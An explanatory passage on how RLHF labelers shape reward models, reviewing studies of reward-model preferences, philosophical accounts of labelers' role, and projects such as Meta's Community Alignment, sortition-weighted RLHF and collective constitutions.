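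In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined how closely that larger model followed the choices in its own training data. They compared two versions, both of which OpenAssistant had trained on three datasets about the quality of answers and summaries. The second had also been trained on Anthropic's comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers scored all 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's data with both versions, counting a pair as correct if the labeler's chosen response scored higher. They also had GPT-4 Turbo judge the responses.

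| Without Anthropic's data | With Anthropic's data | Share of pairs | How often GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 26% | 74% |
| Correct | Correct | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18% | 34% |
| Correct | Wrong | 8% | 47% |

Training on the comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy from 57% in the first version to 74% in the second. Revel and colleagues call the remaining 26% of pairs alignment resistance. These include pairs, 8% of the total, that the first version had scored correctly. Since the second version had trained on these same comparisons, its errors aren't a failure to generalise to new people.

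Much of the 26% may be noise or disagreement among the labelers. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two responses in 73% of the pairs, and the agreement rates in the table cover only the other pairs. Anthropic's workers also agreed poorly with its researchers. A reward model that reproduced every choice would have memorised any mistakes the workers made.

On the pairs that both versions got wrong, GPT-4 Turbo usually disagreed with the labeler too. The labelers may have mislabeled these pairs. Revel and colleagues suggest that the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo may also have learned the same idea of helpfulness in pretraining, but they couldn't check this without the pretraining data.

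The labelers' broader preferences did affect the scores. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo tag each response for 19 features, such as harmlessness, eloquence and a positive tone, then estimated how much each feature added to the reward. Without Anthropic's data, a harmless response scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one with otherwise similar features, but with the data it scored 2.09 points higher. A developer's choice of comparisons can therefore reverse which kind of response a reward model scores higher, even if the model still ranks a quarter of the individual pairs differently from the labeler.

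### The same comparisons with different pretrained models

To find out how much of a reward model's preferences comes from the pretrained model, researchers can train different pretrained models on the same comparisons. The first clue came from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), which introduced a search that scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in a reward model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

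One developer trained two reward models on the same comparisons. The one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward models, the choice of pretrained model explained 27% of the variation in how differently they ranked tokens.

Christian and colleagues then measured this more systematically, with 54 versions of the question and a dictionary that psychologists use to sort words. It separates agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", which concern individual goals, from communion words, such as "love" and "family", which concern relationships. For the Gemma reward models, an average of five of the ten highest-scoring tokens were communion words and none were agency words. For the Llama reward models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. When the researchers asked for the worst thing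 instead, the pattern reversed.

Developers had built those ten reward models in different ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same comparisons, loss and training settings for both. One set of comparisons, Skywork, had about 77,000 pairs. They also took samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another set, Unified Feedback, to see whether more data would remove the difference.

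In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped shrinking. Training raised the Gemma model's score for "choice" and the Llama model's score for "families", but a difference remained. In the other runs, using more comparisons reduced the gap, while their source made little difference. The researchers needed about 100,000 comparisons to bring the Llama and Gemma models close together.

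That threshold applies only to these two models and these two kinds of words. A reward model that started from Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and the gap between it and the other two remained after training on about 100,000 pairs. Another team's reward models, built on Llama and Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. That team had added a training term to preserve the original models' ability to write text, which may also have preserved more of their values.

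The instruction-following versions of Llama and Gemma had already been through further training by their developers, so some of the difference could have come from earlier feedback. Christian and colleagues therefore also looked at the versions that had only been pretrained. Llama still gave relatively more probability to agency words and Gemma to communion words, so at least part of the difference arose before any labelers were involved.

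The researchers also compared the language models directly, using the formula for the best policy in reverse. If that formula turns a starting model into a trained one, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities shows which reward would do it. A raw ratio exaggerates words that neither model would ever say, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

$$\text{score}(y)=\frac{p(y)+q(y)}{2}\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

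Here $p$ is Gemma's probability for a token and $q$ is Llama's. If Gemma gave "Love" a probability of 50% and Llama gave it 10%, the score would be about −0.48. A token with a one-in-a-million chance under Llama would score almost zero, even if it were a thousand times less likely under Gemma. The researchers compared each of three Gemma models with each of seven Llama models. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap usually grew with model size.

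One-word answers are a narrow test, and a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" doesn't show how a reward model would score two long answers about taxes or divorce. The controlled runs also used small models and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training all the weights might remove more of the difference.

Labelers still matter. In the gender, ethnicity and politics experiment, changing whose ratings the models learned from shifted their behaviour across seven pretrained models. To compare the influence of the labelers with that of the pretrained model, researchers could train reward models from several pretrained models on each group's comparisons, then test them all on the same conversations.

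## Should labelers represent the public?

Evidence about whose preferences a reward model encodes doesn't settle whose preferences it should encode. Ouyang and colleagues discuss this in a section of the InstructGPT paper called "Who are we aligning to?", which describes four groups that influenced the model:

- the labelers who produced the training data, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia;
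- OpenAI's researchers, who wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases;
- OpenAI's customers, who wrote most of the prompts;
- the narrow circle those customers came from, since for most of the project OpenAI admitted people from a waitlist that had started with its own employees.

Hiring a representative sample of the public would change who the labelers are, but not what customers ask the model to do. If most customers wanted advertising copy, a cross-section of the public could pick the best slogans, but nobody would ask them whether they would rather have a model that explains benefit forms well. Customers' wishes can also conflict with their users' wishes. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants people to spend as much time as possible on its platform.

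The researchers don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences, and they say nobody can train a system that matches everyone's preferences at once or makes trade-offs everyone would endorse. They suggest separate models for groups with different values as one option. This would help with conflicting preferences, but each model could still affect people outside its group, and someone would have to decide which groups get one. Some choices of labelers are still fairer than others, just as some ways of making tax law are fairer than others even though no tax law pleases everyone.

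### Four objections

One objection is that the people affected by a model's behaviour had no say in it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) separates this from whether the model behaves well. It calls a system legitimate if the people subject to it widely believe that those in charge exercise their power rightfully. Social media platforms improved in some respects, but the public still asked why a few companies should control what people see and say online. Surveys showing that users like a model's answers would therefore not meet this objection.

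Critics can also object that when a company selects labelers because they agree with its researchers, it passes off its own views as human preference. If someone asks why an assistant refuses to tell a certain joke, the company can reply that people preferred the refusal, even though it hired people who were likely to prefer it. The company can then avoid responsibility for behaviour it wanted.

Even with a representative pool of labelers, majorities can override the people most affected. A group that makes up 1% of the public will make up about 1% of the pool, and training can almost eliminate the answer a minority prefers, as in the earlier 60/40 example. *Justice After Identity* (2026) notes that a system can reflect majority values while placing serious burdens on minorities. Some of the majority's preferences may also be about how other people live. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence,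 Values, and Alignment*, points out that automatically counting such preferences can restrict those people's freedom, and that some preferences are malicious.

Labelers only chose between responses during a paid task, so describing their choices as "human values" overstates what was measured. Gabriel distinguishes six things that an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, and moral values. These can conflict. For example, someone with an addiction may choose what harms them, and someone who has had few opportunities may have learned to want little. The inconsistent ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues found suggest that some labels don't reflect a preference at all.

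The wording also matters outside research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that researchers rarely define values, while companies market "value-aligned" products to governments. The InstructGPT paper's introduction is more careful, describing the target as the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly labelers and researchers, and explicitly not as "human values".

### Three accounts of what labelers are for

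Whether these objections succeed depends on what labelers are supposed to do. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three accounts of their role: extension, evidence and authority. The accounts differ on what a developer should do when it disagrees with a labeler.

On the extension account, labelers apply the designers' judgment to cases that the designers have no time to consider. A label that departs from that judgment is a mistake, and the designers can overrule it. The developer should therefore hire people who can predict what the designers would say, and check their labels against the designers' own. Taking a majority vote reduces mistakes, provided that labelers make different ones.

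On the evidence account, labelers may know something that the designers don't, so a designer who disagrees with them has a reason to reconsider. How to choose labelers and combine their answers depends on what the labels are evidence of. If the question is factual, such as whether a dose is safe, the developer should hire people with the relevant knowledge. Agreement among them is a useful check because they are all judging the same fact. A majority vote is reasonable if each labeler is right more often than wrong. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority will be right about 84% of the time, but if each is right only 45% of the time, that falls to about 16%.

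To learn what a community thinks, a developer needs a representative sample of it, or people who are good at judging its opinion. Low agreement among labelers is then no longer a sign of bad labels, because the community itself may be divided. To check the labels, the developer could instead draw a second sample and see whether a similar share of people choose each answer. It should keep those shares when combining the labels, because a majority vote would discard information about how divided the community is.

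On the authority account, labelers have some right to decide because of whom they represent. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". The designers then have a reason to follow the labelers' decision even if they still think it is wrong, though the labelers' discretion may have limits. A single paid labeler has no such right, but Coyne argues that labelers can acquire it if the developer selects them randomly or representatively and agrees to accept their authority.

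A developer that has agreed that labelers should represent the public can't remove them for disagreeing with the developer or with each other. It can check the procedure, for example by comparing the people who declined to take part with those who accepted. How to combine the labelers' votes is a question of fairness. Majority rule is the usual starting point, and people who lose a vote have more reason to accept the result when they vote on many issues and can win on others.

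### An offensive joke

Suppose a user writing a best man's speech asks for a joke about the groom's stutter, and the model writes one. The table applies each account to this joke, using invented results.

| What the labels are for | Question for the labelers | Result | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Does the joke break the company's rule against mocking disabilities? | 9 of 10 labelers say no, but the designers say yes | Overrules the labelers and clarifies the rule |
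| Evidence of harm | Do jokes like this make people who stutter less willing to speak? | Most people who stutter and most speech therapists say yes | Takes this as a reason to think the joke harmful |
| Evidence of opinion | Do you find the joke offensive? | 30% of a representative sample say yes | Records 30%, then decides what to do about it |
| Authority | Should the assistant write jokes like this? | 55% of a randomly chosen panel say yes | Allows the joke, even if the designers dislike it |

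One person could say, without contradicting themselves, that the joke breaks the rule, that it doesn't offend them, and that the assistant should be allowed to write it. If labelers are asked only which response is better, some will judge by the rule, some by whether they are offended, and some by what the assistant should be allowed to write, and the reward model will merge their answers. Coyne calls this fragmentation and suspects that it explains some of the low agreement between labelers. His example is InstructGPT's instruction to make sure responses are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves labelers unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own standards.

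Coyne classifies InstructGPT as a case of extension, in which labelers extend the designers' judgment, because the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The screening test fits this classification less well, because OpenAI wanted labelers who were sensitive to different groups' preferences but measured how closely candidates agreed with its own researchers. Coyne accepts that designers may want their model to follow a community's view, and that labelers can then extend the designers' judgment by supplying evidence about that community. But to select labelers for that purpose, OpenAI would have needed to score candidates against what members of those groups found offensive.

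Extension and authority can't be combined in this way, because selecting labelers for agreement with the designers removes the independence that would give the labelers' decision any authority. Coyne therefore recommends collecting data separately for different qualities. For example, designers could decide matters of style, and a representative body could decide political controversies. This would cost more and leave open how much each quality counts. Coyne answers that the developer can approach the weighting in the same way, by asking whether designers, evidence or a representative body should settle it.

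### Testing the objections

If labelers only apply the company's rules, an unrepresentative pool is not a fault in itself. A cross-section of the public hired to apply the rule about disabilities would have no more say over it than anyone else. The designers wrote the rule, so they must answer for it by publishing their rules, giving reasons for them, and accepting responsibility when a model that follows them causes harm. Coyne sees this clear responsibility as an advantage of the extension account. The account also fits *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which describes current practice as AI companies writing policies and then training them into their models through feedback.

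The complaint that people had no say then applies to the rules. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask when having no say would wrong someone, using the example of an assistant that refuses to buy meat. They argue that the refusal coerces the user only if the user can't easily buy meat another way, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce people who can shop elsewhere. Competition between differently trained assistants might therefore answer the complaint without a vote.

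That defence fails if one assistant becomes the standard way to shop, or if its competitors all refuse too. Steingrüber and Baum therefore want safeguards against monopolies and against AI systems that are too uniform. Competition also does little for people who aren't users. The groom didn't choose the best man's assistant, and a job applicant can't change the model an employer uses to score applications.

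Researchers also disagree about whether RLHF could ever give people a say. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that RLHF provides neither enough evidence nor enough political legitimacy for responses on morally controversial subjects. Steingrüber and Baum reply that RLHF is only a technique for putting norms into a model, and that either experts or the public could supply the judgments. They are right about the algorithm, but a developer can still let its labelers decide the norms. Anthropic largely did this, so its choice of workers partly determined the norms.

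Whether a company can fairly be accused of passing off its own views as human preference depends on how it describes its labelers. Screening labelers for agreement with the designers is appropriate when their job is to apply the designers' judgment. But it is misleading to then present the results as independent evidence or as the public's decision, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering". Ouyang and colleagues avoided this by stating that their own preferences shaped the model.

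The objection about majorities is often an argument against copying the make-up of the public. In a representative sample of 1,000 people, perhaps ten would stutter. If all ten objected to the joke, they would add only one percentage point to the total. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to labelers from the affected group, but this has limits when the group is so small. To give these ten people a third of the total weight, the developer would have to count each answer about 50 times, including any careless ones. Recruiting several hundred people who stutter would be more reliable, but would make the sample deliberately unrepresentative.

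Coyne makes a related distinction between a representative pool, which roughly matches the population, and a diverse one, which includes a wide range of people. Diversity matters more when labelers supply evidence of harm, because people exposed to a harm may notice it when others don't. On the authority account, the case is less clear, because equal votes can be defended as fair, but so can giving more weight to the people a decision affects most. Data about their preferences can't determine how much extra weight they should get.

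None of the three accounts supports the phrase "human values". A survey can show that 30% of a sample found a joke offensive, and a panel can decide that an assistant may tell it, but neither shows whether the joke is wrong. *Justice After Identity* treats preferences as evidence relevant to alignment but not as the final standard. Developers can at least avoid falsely claiming to represent human values by stating who made the choices and what question those people answered.

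### Replies to the objections

Developers can reply that many tasks, such as checking a dose or a computer program, need competent labelers more than representative ones. Steingrüber and Baum add that the mathematical case for large groups assumes independent and competent voters, and that experts could use majority votes too. This reply works for questions with a correct answer, but not for the other judgments that go into the same label. Coyne notes that even "helpfulness" combines correctness and coherence with complexity and length. Expertise often can't settle how complex or long the answers users get should be.

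Some questions of fact also involve a choice about what the assistant should say. Coyne's example is whether it should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He accepts that there is a fact about who won, but would have a representative body decide whether the assistant should refuse. That body might vote to withhold the truth from people who ask for it. A developer that adopted this proposal would need to limit in advance what the body could decide, and justify those limits itself.

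Another reply is that labelers' backgrounds shouldn't matter, because labelers who follow instructions may not be voicing their own views. A labeler who enjoys the joke about the groom can still mark it as breaking the rule. Lambert's textbook on RLHF (2025) lists as an open question whether professional crowdworkers follow the preferences they are told to apply or their own values. The answer probably varies with the instructions. A ban on financial advice leaves less room for personal judgment than a request to choose the less harmful response. In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, men and women who answered the same questions about toxicity gave different ratings on average.

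A developer could test the reply by asking labelers from different groups to judge the same responses twice, once under the developer's rules and once according to their own views. If the groups differed only when giving their own views, the rules would be keeping those views out of the labels. The rules could still be unfair, and the people who wrote them would be more clearly responsible for the result.

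Companies also have a legitimate interest in how their products talk. Coyne argues from this that designers should be allowed to choose an assistant's tone, since other people have little standing to demand an excited or a neutral one. The argument is much weaker for political questions, where an assistant's answers may affect people who have no stake in the company's brand.

### Principles that people with different morals could endorse

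Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argues that finding the true moral theory would not end moral disagreement, because evidence and argument could not persuade all reasonable people to accept it. Building AI on that theory would therefore impose it on everyone else. He proposes instead to look for fair principles for AI that people can endorse while keeping their different moral beliefs. For example, a religious person might support a principle against demeaning others because human life is sacred, and a secular person because humiliation causes suffering. Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles.

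The first is to look for principles that people already share, such as human rights. Rights against violence have wide support but give an assistant no guidance in most conversations. Rights to goods such as health care offer more guidance but have less support. Ethical codes for AI have similar problems. Gabriel cites a comparison of 84 documents that found convergence on principles such as fairness and privacy, but also substantial disagreement about what they mean. Companies and other private organisations wrote the largest share of the documents, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia had little representation.

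A second approach is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. Someone deciding about the wedding joke wouldn't know whether they were the best man, a guest or the groom. Google DeepMind (2023) reports an experiment in which participants who reasoned behind such a veil were more likely to choose an AI that helped the most disadvantaged. This suggests that how a developer frames a question can change the answer, even if it asks the same people. The experiment doesn't show that people would agree on detailed rules, and participants can't actually forget their own beliefs.

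People could also combine their views through voting and discussion. Gabriel thinks this can make principles both legitimate and well-reasoned, but no voting rule satisfies every reasonable condition, and people would first have to agree on who votes and how. Steingrüber and Baum also point out that the procedure itself needs to be justified, and they worry that people with very different values might agree only on principles too weak to guide an AI system.

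For all three approaches, Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since people in the past accepted serious injustices. Representation is therefore not enough, because a perfectly representative pool of labelers in a society that accepted slavery would have produced a reward model that accepted it too.

Gabriel's argument doesn't require labelers to be representative of the public. The public could help set the principles, and trained labelers could apply them, extending the public's judgment instead of the company's. *A Matter of Principle* (2025), which Gabriel wrote with Geoff Keeling, develops the idea that AI should be aligned with principles that come from fair processes. Ouyang and colleagues cite Gabriel's earlier paper, but say that, for simplicity, they trained InstructGPT to follow the user's inferred intention.

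This division of work would still leave decisions to labelers. A principle against demeaning people doesn't settle whether an affectionate joke about the groom's stutter is acceptable at a wedding, especially if he tells such jokes himself. The developer would have to check that its labelers interpret the principle as the people who agreed to it intended, by asking those people about particular cases as well as general principles.

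## Attempts to widen who is asked

Several teams have tried to give more people influence over how models behave. Meta hired labelers in five countries and gave them more varied responses to choose from. Researchers at Cornell University reweighted existing feedback to match the US population. Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public for views that could become written rules, which AI models then applied.

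### Meta's survey of 15,000 people

Labelers can only choose between the responses a developer shows them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those responses differ in ways that matter to people. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and matched each sample to the country's population on age, gender, education and region, plus race in the United States.

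Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and picked one of four responses. Two leaned towards opposite values, one was balanced, and the last was an ordinary response from Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B. Most prompts tested one of two contrasts from the World Values Survey:

- traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, against secular-rational values, which stress reason and individual choice;
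- survival values, which stress economic and physical security, against self-expression values, which stress tolerance and having a say in decisions.

Preferences varied widely within every country but followed similar patterns across countries. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place the responses on the same two scales. In English, nearly all the responses fell in the secular-rational and self-expression region, which contained only 41% of the participants' scores.

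The 41% figure excludes cases where participants chose Llama's ordinary response, which Americans did 61% of the time and Indians 35%. The researchers excluded these choices because the ordinary response usually leaned the same way as one of the others, giving that side two of the four options. Including these choices shifted preferences towards self-expression but left them balanced between traditional and secular-rational values. The survey is good evidence that people's preferences vary more than models' responses do, but it doesn't show that ordinary responses fail 59% of people.

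### Why similar responses hide disagreement

The paper gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". If every response offers secular comfort, labelers who would prefer words about faith can't express that preference, however many of them are hired, and the reward model learns nothing about it.

Developers usually generate the responses separately, with some randomness in the choice of words. The responses often express the same values in different wording. When a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four of GPT-4o's responses began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. Averaged over the models, a set of four responses included one with traditional values 15% of the time and one with survival values 30% of the time.

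Generating more responses in the same way is an inefficient solution. If each response has an independent chance $q$ of expressing traditional values, the chance that a set of $n$ responses includes at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

A 15% chance with four responses implies that $q$ is about 4%. A developer would need about 23 responses per prompt to raise that chance to 60%, and more if some prompts almost never produce a traditional response.

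Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead asked a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each response makes another of the same kind less likely. For the procrastination message, one of GPT-4o's new responses defended slowing down, and another suggested working for only five minutes. Sets of four now included traditional values 60% of the time and survival values 53% of the time, although the instruction mentioned neither.

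### The gain in learning preferences

The researchers tested whether varied responses make preferences easier to learn. They paired prompts from PRISM with three sets of responses: ordinary ones from one Llama model, PRISM's original ones from 21 models, and varied ones from the same Llama model. GPT-4o served as the labeler, choosing the most traditional response in one run, the most secular-rational in another, and so on.

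The researchers trained models on these choices and had GPT-4o judge whether the trained model's responses or the original model's better expressed the target value. The table shows how often GPT-4o picked the trained model, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. A score of 50% means training made no difference.

| Value to learn | Ordinary responses, one model | PRISM's responses, 21 models | Varied responses, one model |
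|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Varied responses from one model worked much better than ordinary responses from 21 models. Across the two Llama models and three training methods, scores with varied responses ranged from 55% to 96%. Gains were generally smallest for secular-rational values, which the models' default responses already reflected. Putting ten example choices in the prompt, without any training, helped less. With this method, the smaller model scored lower on survival values with varied responses (43%) than with PRISM's original responses (49%).

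GPT-4o applied a single criterion more consistently than most labelers would. A real person who likes traditional values might still reject a traditional response because it is long or wrong. The experiment shows that the choice of responses can limit what a model learns in training, but it doesn't show how much better a model would suit real people.

In the earlier PRISM results, a shared reward model predicted new participants' choices as accurately as those of people in its training data. One reason may be that the responses they chose between rarely differed on the values that divide people.

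### The Community Alignment dataset

In 2025, Meta used the new method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 labelers in the same five countries. About 66% are in languages other than English. Each conversation began with three varied responses and one ordinary one. Meta told labelers to rely only on their own opinions and not to consider what the company might value, nearly the opposite of InstructGPT's approach.

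At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of opinion on any one prompt, since a 6–4 result is consistent with true support anywhere from about 31% to 83%. But across thousands of prompts, researchers can estimate how often people are evenly divided and how often they nearly all agree, which they can't do with one label per comparison.

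The shared prompts mostly avoid the subjects where representation matters most. Meta used a language model to draft them and told it to leave out politics, health, hate speech and human rights, among other topics. Labelers could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but other people didn't judge the responses to those prompts.

Meta's main attention test had clear right answers, so it did not screen labelers for shared opinions. For example, a prompt might ask for a school science essay when only one of the responses was an essay and the others were about a cruise, a recipe and a joke. Labelers who failed such tests twice during training had to leave, and Meta removed more than 350 people in all for failing various checks.

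Recruiting these labelers was harder. Meta hired them through a data-labeling company, not YouGov, and wanted them to resemble each country's users of generative AI. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Everyone needed some English, because the instructions were in English and auditors checked written explanations in English. In India, 69% of the labelers were men, and in the United States, 77% had completed post-secondary education. Meta identified a subset of 2,215 people that is roughly balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education or politics.

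Community Alignment gives people real alternatives to choose from, which a larger sample alone would not do. But the dataset underrepresents people who are hard to recruit, and it doesn't settle what to do when labelers disagree. An ordinary reward model trained on the data will still merge everyone's choices into one score.

### A panel drawn by lot

Citizens' assemblies have a similar recruitment problem, because volunteers rarely resemble the public. Organisers often use sortition, a lottery among volunteers with quotas for traits such as age and education. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied this idea to feedback people had already given.

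One tested method, Hard Panel, draws a single panel that meets the quotas and trains only on its members' comparisons. The other, Soft Panel, trains on everyone's comparisons, weighted by each person's chance of being drawn.

For example, imagine ten volunteers, eight with degrees and two without, in a country where half of adults have degrees. A panel of four needs two people from each group. Both people without degrees are certain to get a place, while each graduate has a 25% chance.

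| | Chance of selection | Share of influence without weights | Share in Hard Panel | Share in Soft Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 8 graduates | 25% | 10% | 25% if drawn, otherwise 0% | 6.25% |
| Each of 2 non-graduates | 100% | 10% | 25% | 25% |

If six of the graduates prefer response A and everyone else prefers B, A has 60% support without weights. In Soft Panel it has 37.5%, because each of the six graduates has a weight of 6.25%. In Hard Panel, support for A depends on the draw. It is 50% if both graduates on the panel prefer A, 25% if one does, and 0% if neither does. The average over all possible draws is also 37.5%.

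The same holds for the training loss. If $k$ is the size of the panel, $p_i$ is person $i$'s chance of selection and $L_i$ is the average loss on that person's comparisons, then

$$\text{average Hard Panel loss over all draws} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i p_i L_i = \text{Soft Panel loss}$$

The chances add up to $k$, so dividing each by $k$ turns them into shares. Using each person's average loss also prevents people who made more comparisons from having more influence, as they do in ordinary reward-model training.

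### What the panels changed

Sana and colleagues used comparisons from 1,394 PRISM participants and set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 people. They then trained Llama models on different parts of the data with DPO, which doesn't need a separate reward model. The baselines were the untrained model, a model trained on all the comparisons weighted equally, and one trained on PRISM's own representative US sample.

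To compare them, the researchers used 75 principles from Anthropic's public consultation, described below. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions about each principle, then ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, with the answers in random order. The table gives the results for models with 8 billion parameters. The number of passes is roughly estimated from the length of training.

| Training data | People | Comparisons | Passes through the data | Rank |
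|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 1 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyone, without weights | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 4 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Hard Panel beat the model trained on everyone 61.8% of the time and the model trained on PRISM's US sample 57.6% of the time. Soft Panel beat the model trained on everyone only 52.0% of the time. The models ranked in the same order at 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

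Sana and colleagues conclude that representative feedback brings models closer to the public's values. But representation alone doesn't easily explain Hard Panel's large lead over Soft Panel, because the two have the same loss on average in the paper's mathematics. The lead could come from the particular 145 people drawn, or from training. All the models had the same number of updates, so those with smaller datasets made many more passes through their data, and the ranking follows the number of passes.

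The researchers partly addressed this by training less on the two smaller datasets, so that those models' weights changed about as much as in the other runs. The ranking stayed the same, but those two models still made about 12 and 7 passes through their data. A better control would be to draw several panels of 145 people without quotas. If they did as well as Hard Panel, the quotas would not be the cause.

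Soft Panel's comparison with the unweighted model avoids the problem of repeated data, but the gain is small. Part of that gain may come from giving each person equal influence before applying the quotas.

The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of the 145 members took part from the United States, and 27 were from the United Kingdom. A British retiree may match an American on age, religion and education without sharing American views. Demographic traits also predict individuals' preferences poorly, so quotas can correct only the part of the bias that is associated with those traits.

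Sortition addresses the over-representation of some groups in a pool, as long as the pool includes enough people from the others. It can't add people who never took part or protect minorities from being outvoted. PRISM's participants rated responses long before anyone drew the panel. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, they never discussed the issues together and had no authority to make decisions.

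### Asking the public for principles

Both of those projects train models on people's choices between responses. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, an AI rater makes many of these choices. The developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and the AI rater judges which of two responses fits a principle better. The developer can then train a reward model on the AI rater's choices, as with a labeler's.

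*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) used public input to write the constitution, in a project Anthropic had announced in October 2023. Nearly two years after that announcement, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported on a public survey about its Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave.

| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's survey |
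|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 1,000 US adults, broadly representative by age, gender, income and geography | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States |
| What they contributed | 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes | Rankings of four responses per prompt, with reasons |
| Who turned this into rules | The project's four lead researchers | OpenAI's researchers and AI models |
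| Who decided | The research team | OpenAI's internal reviewers |

Anthropic's participants supplied rules for the AI rater to apply to particular cases, whereas OpenAI's participants judged particular cases and left the rules for others to infer.

In the Anthropic project, participants could propose statements about how an AI should behave and vote on other people's. Participants cast about 38 votes each on average, and each statement received about 34, so a typical participant judged only a small part of the list. The researchers used the votes to select statements, then grouped and rewrote them as principles. Someone could have supported many of the statements and still disliked the combined constitution.

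*Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports that the model trained on the public's constitution performed at least as well as the one trained on Anthropic's own. This is evidence that public input needn't make a model worse, but it doesn't show that the model does what the public asked. *C3AI* (2025) notes that no one had yet studied how closely such a model follows any specific principle in its constitution.

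*Alignment as Jurisprudence* also notes that the process is a kind of majority rule. If 60% of voters support a principle and it enters the constitution, the AI rater applies it to everyone. Unlike a comparison of responses, a written rule can include exceptions for minorities, but only if enough people vote for them or the researchers add them.

### OpenAI's survey and its internal review

OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each one, it generated three responses that reflected different opinions and added a fourth from GPT-4o. This gave participants real alternatives, as in Meta's dataset. Participants ranked the responses and explained their choices. They had to read English but could write their reasons in their own language.

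OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having GPT-5 Thinking use the document to rank the same responses. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, suggested new wording, and tested whether the wording brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' reasons supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method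 missed.

The proposals then went to OpenAI's internal reviewers, who also considered safety policy, practical limits and risks such as mass political manipulation. OpenAI made the final decisions, adopting some changes, postponing others, and rejecting some on principle or because they weren't feasible. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

One reason to keep a final review is that someone judging a single persuasive political message can't see what would happen if a model wrote millions of them. But reviewers who can reject any proposal can also reject those that are merely inconvenient for the company. Publishing the data, as OpenAI did, at least lets outsiders look for disagreements that didn't lead to changes.

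### Criteria written by participants

The same survey asked participants to write criteria for good responses and rate each one from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned these criteria into scoring guides for 986 prompts. One version of the dataset keeps all the usable criteria, including those that conflict. The other keeps up to four popular criteria per prompt that should be compatible.

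In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, its weight is $5 \times 16^{1/4} = 10$. A criterion rated 10 by its author alone has the same weight. A different formula could give the larger group more influence, so after people write down their views, someone still has to decide how to combine them.

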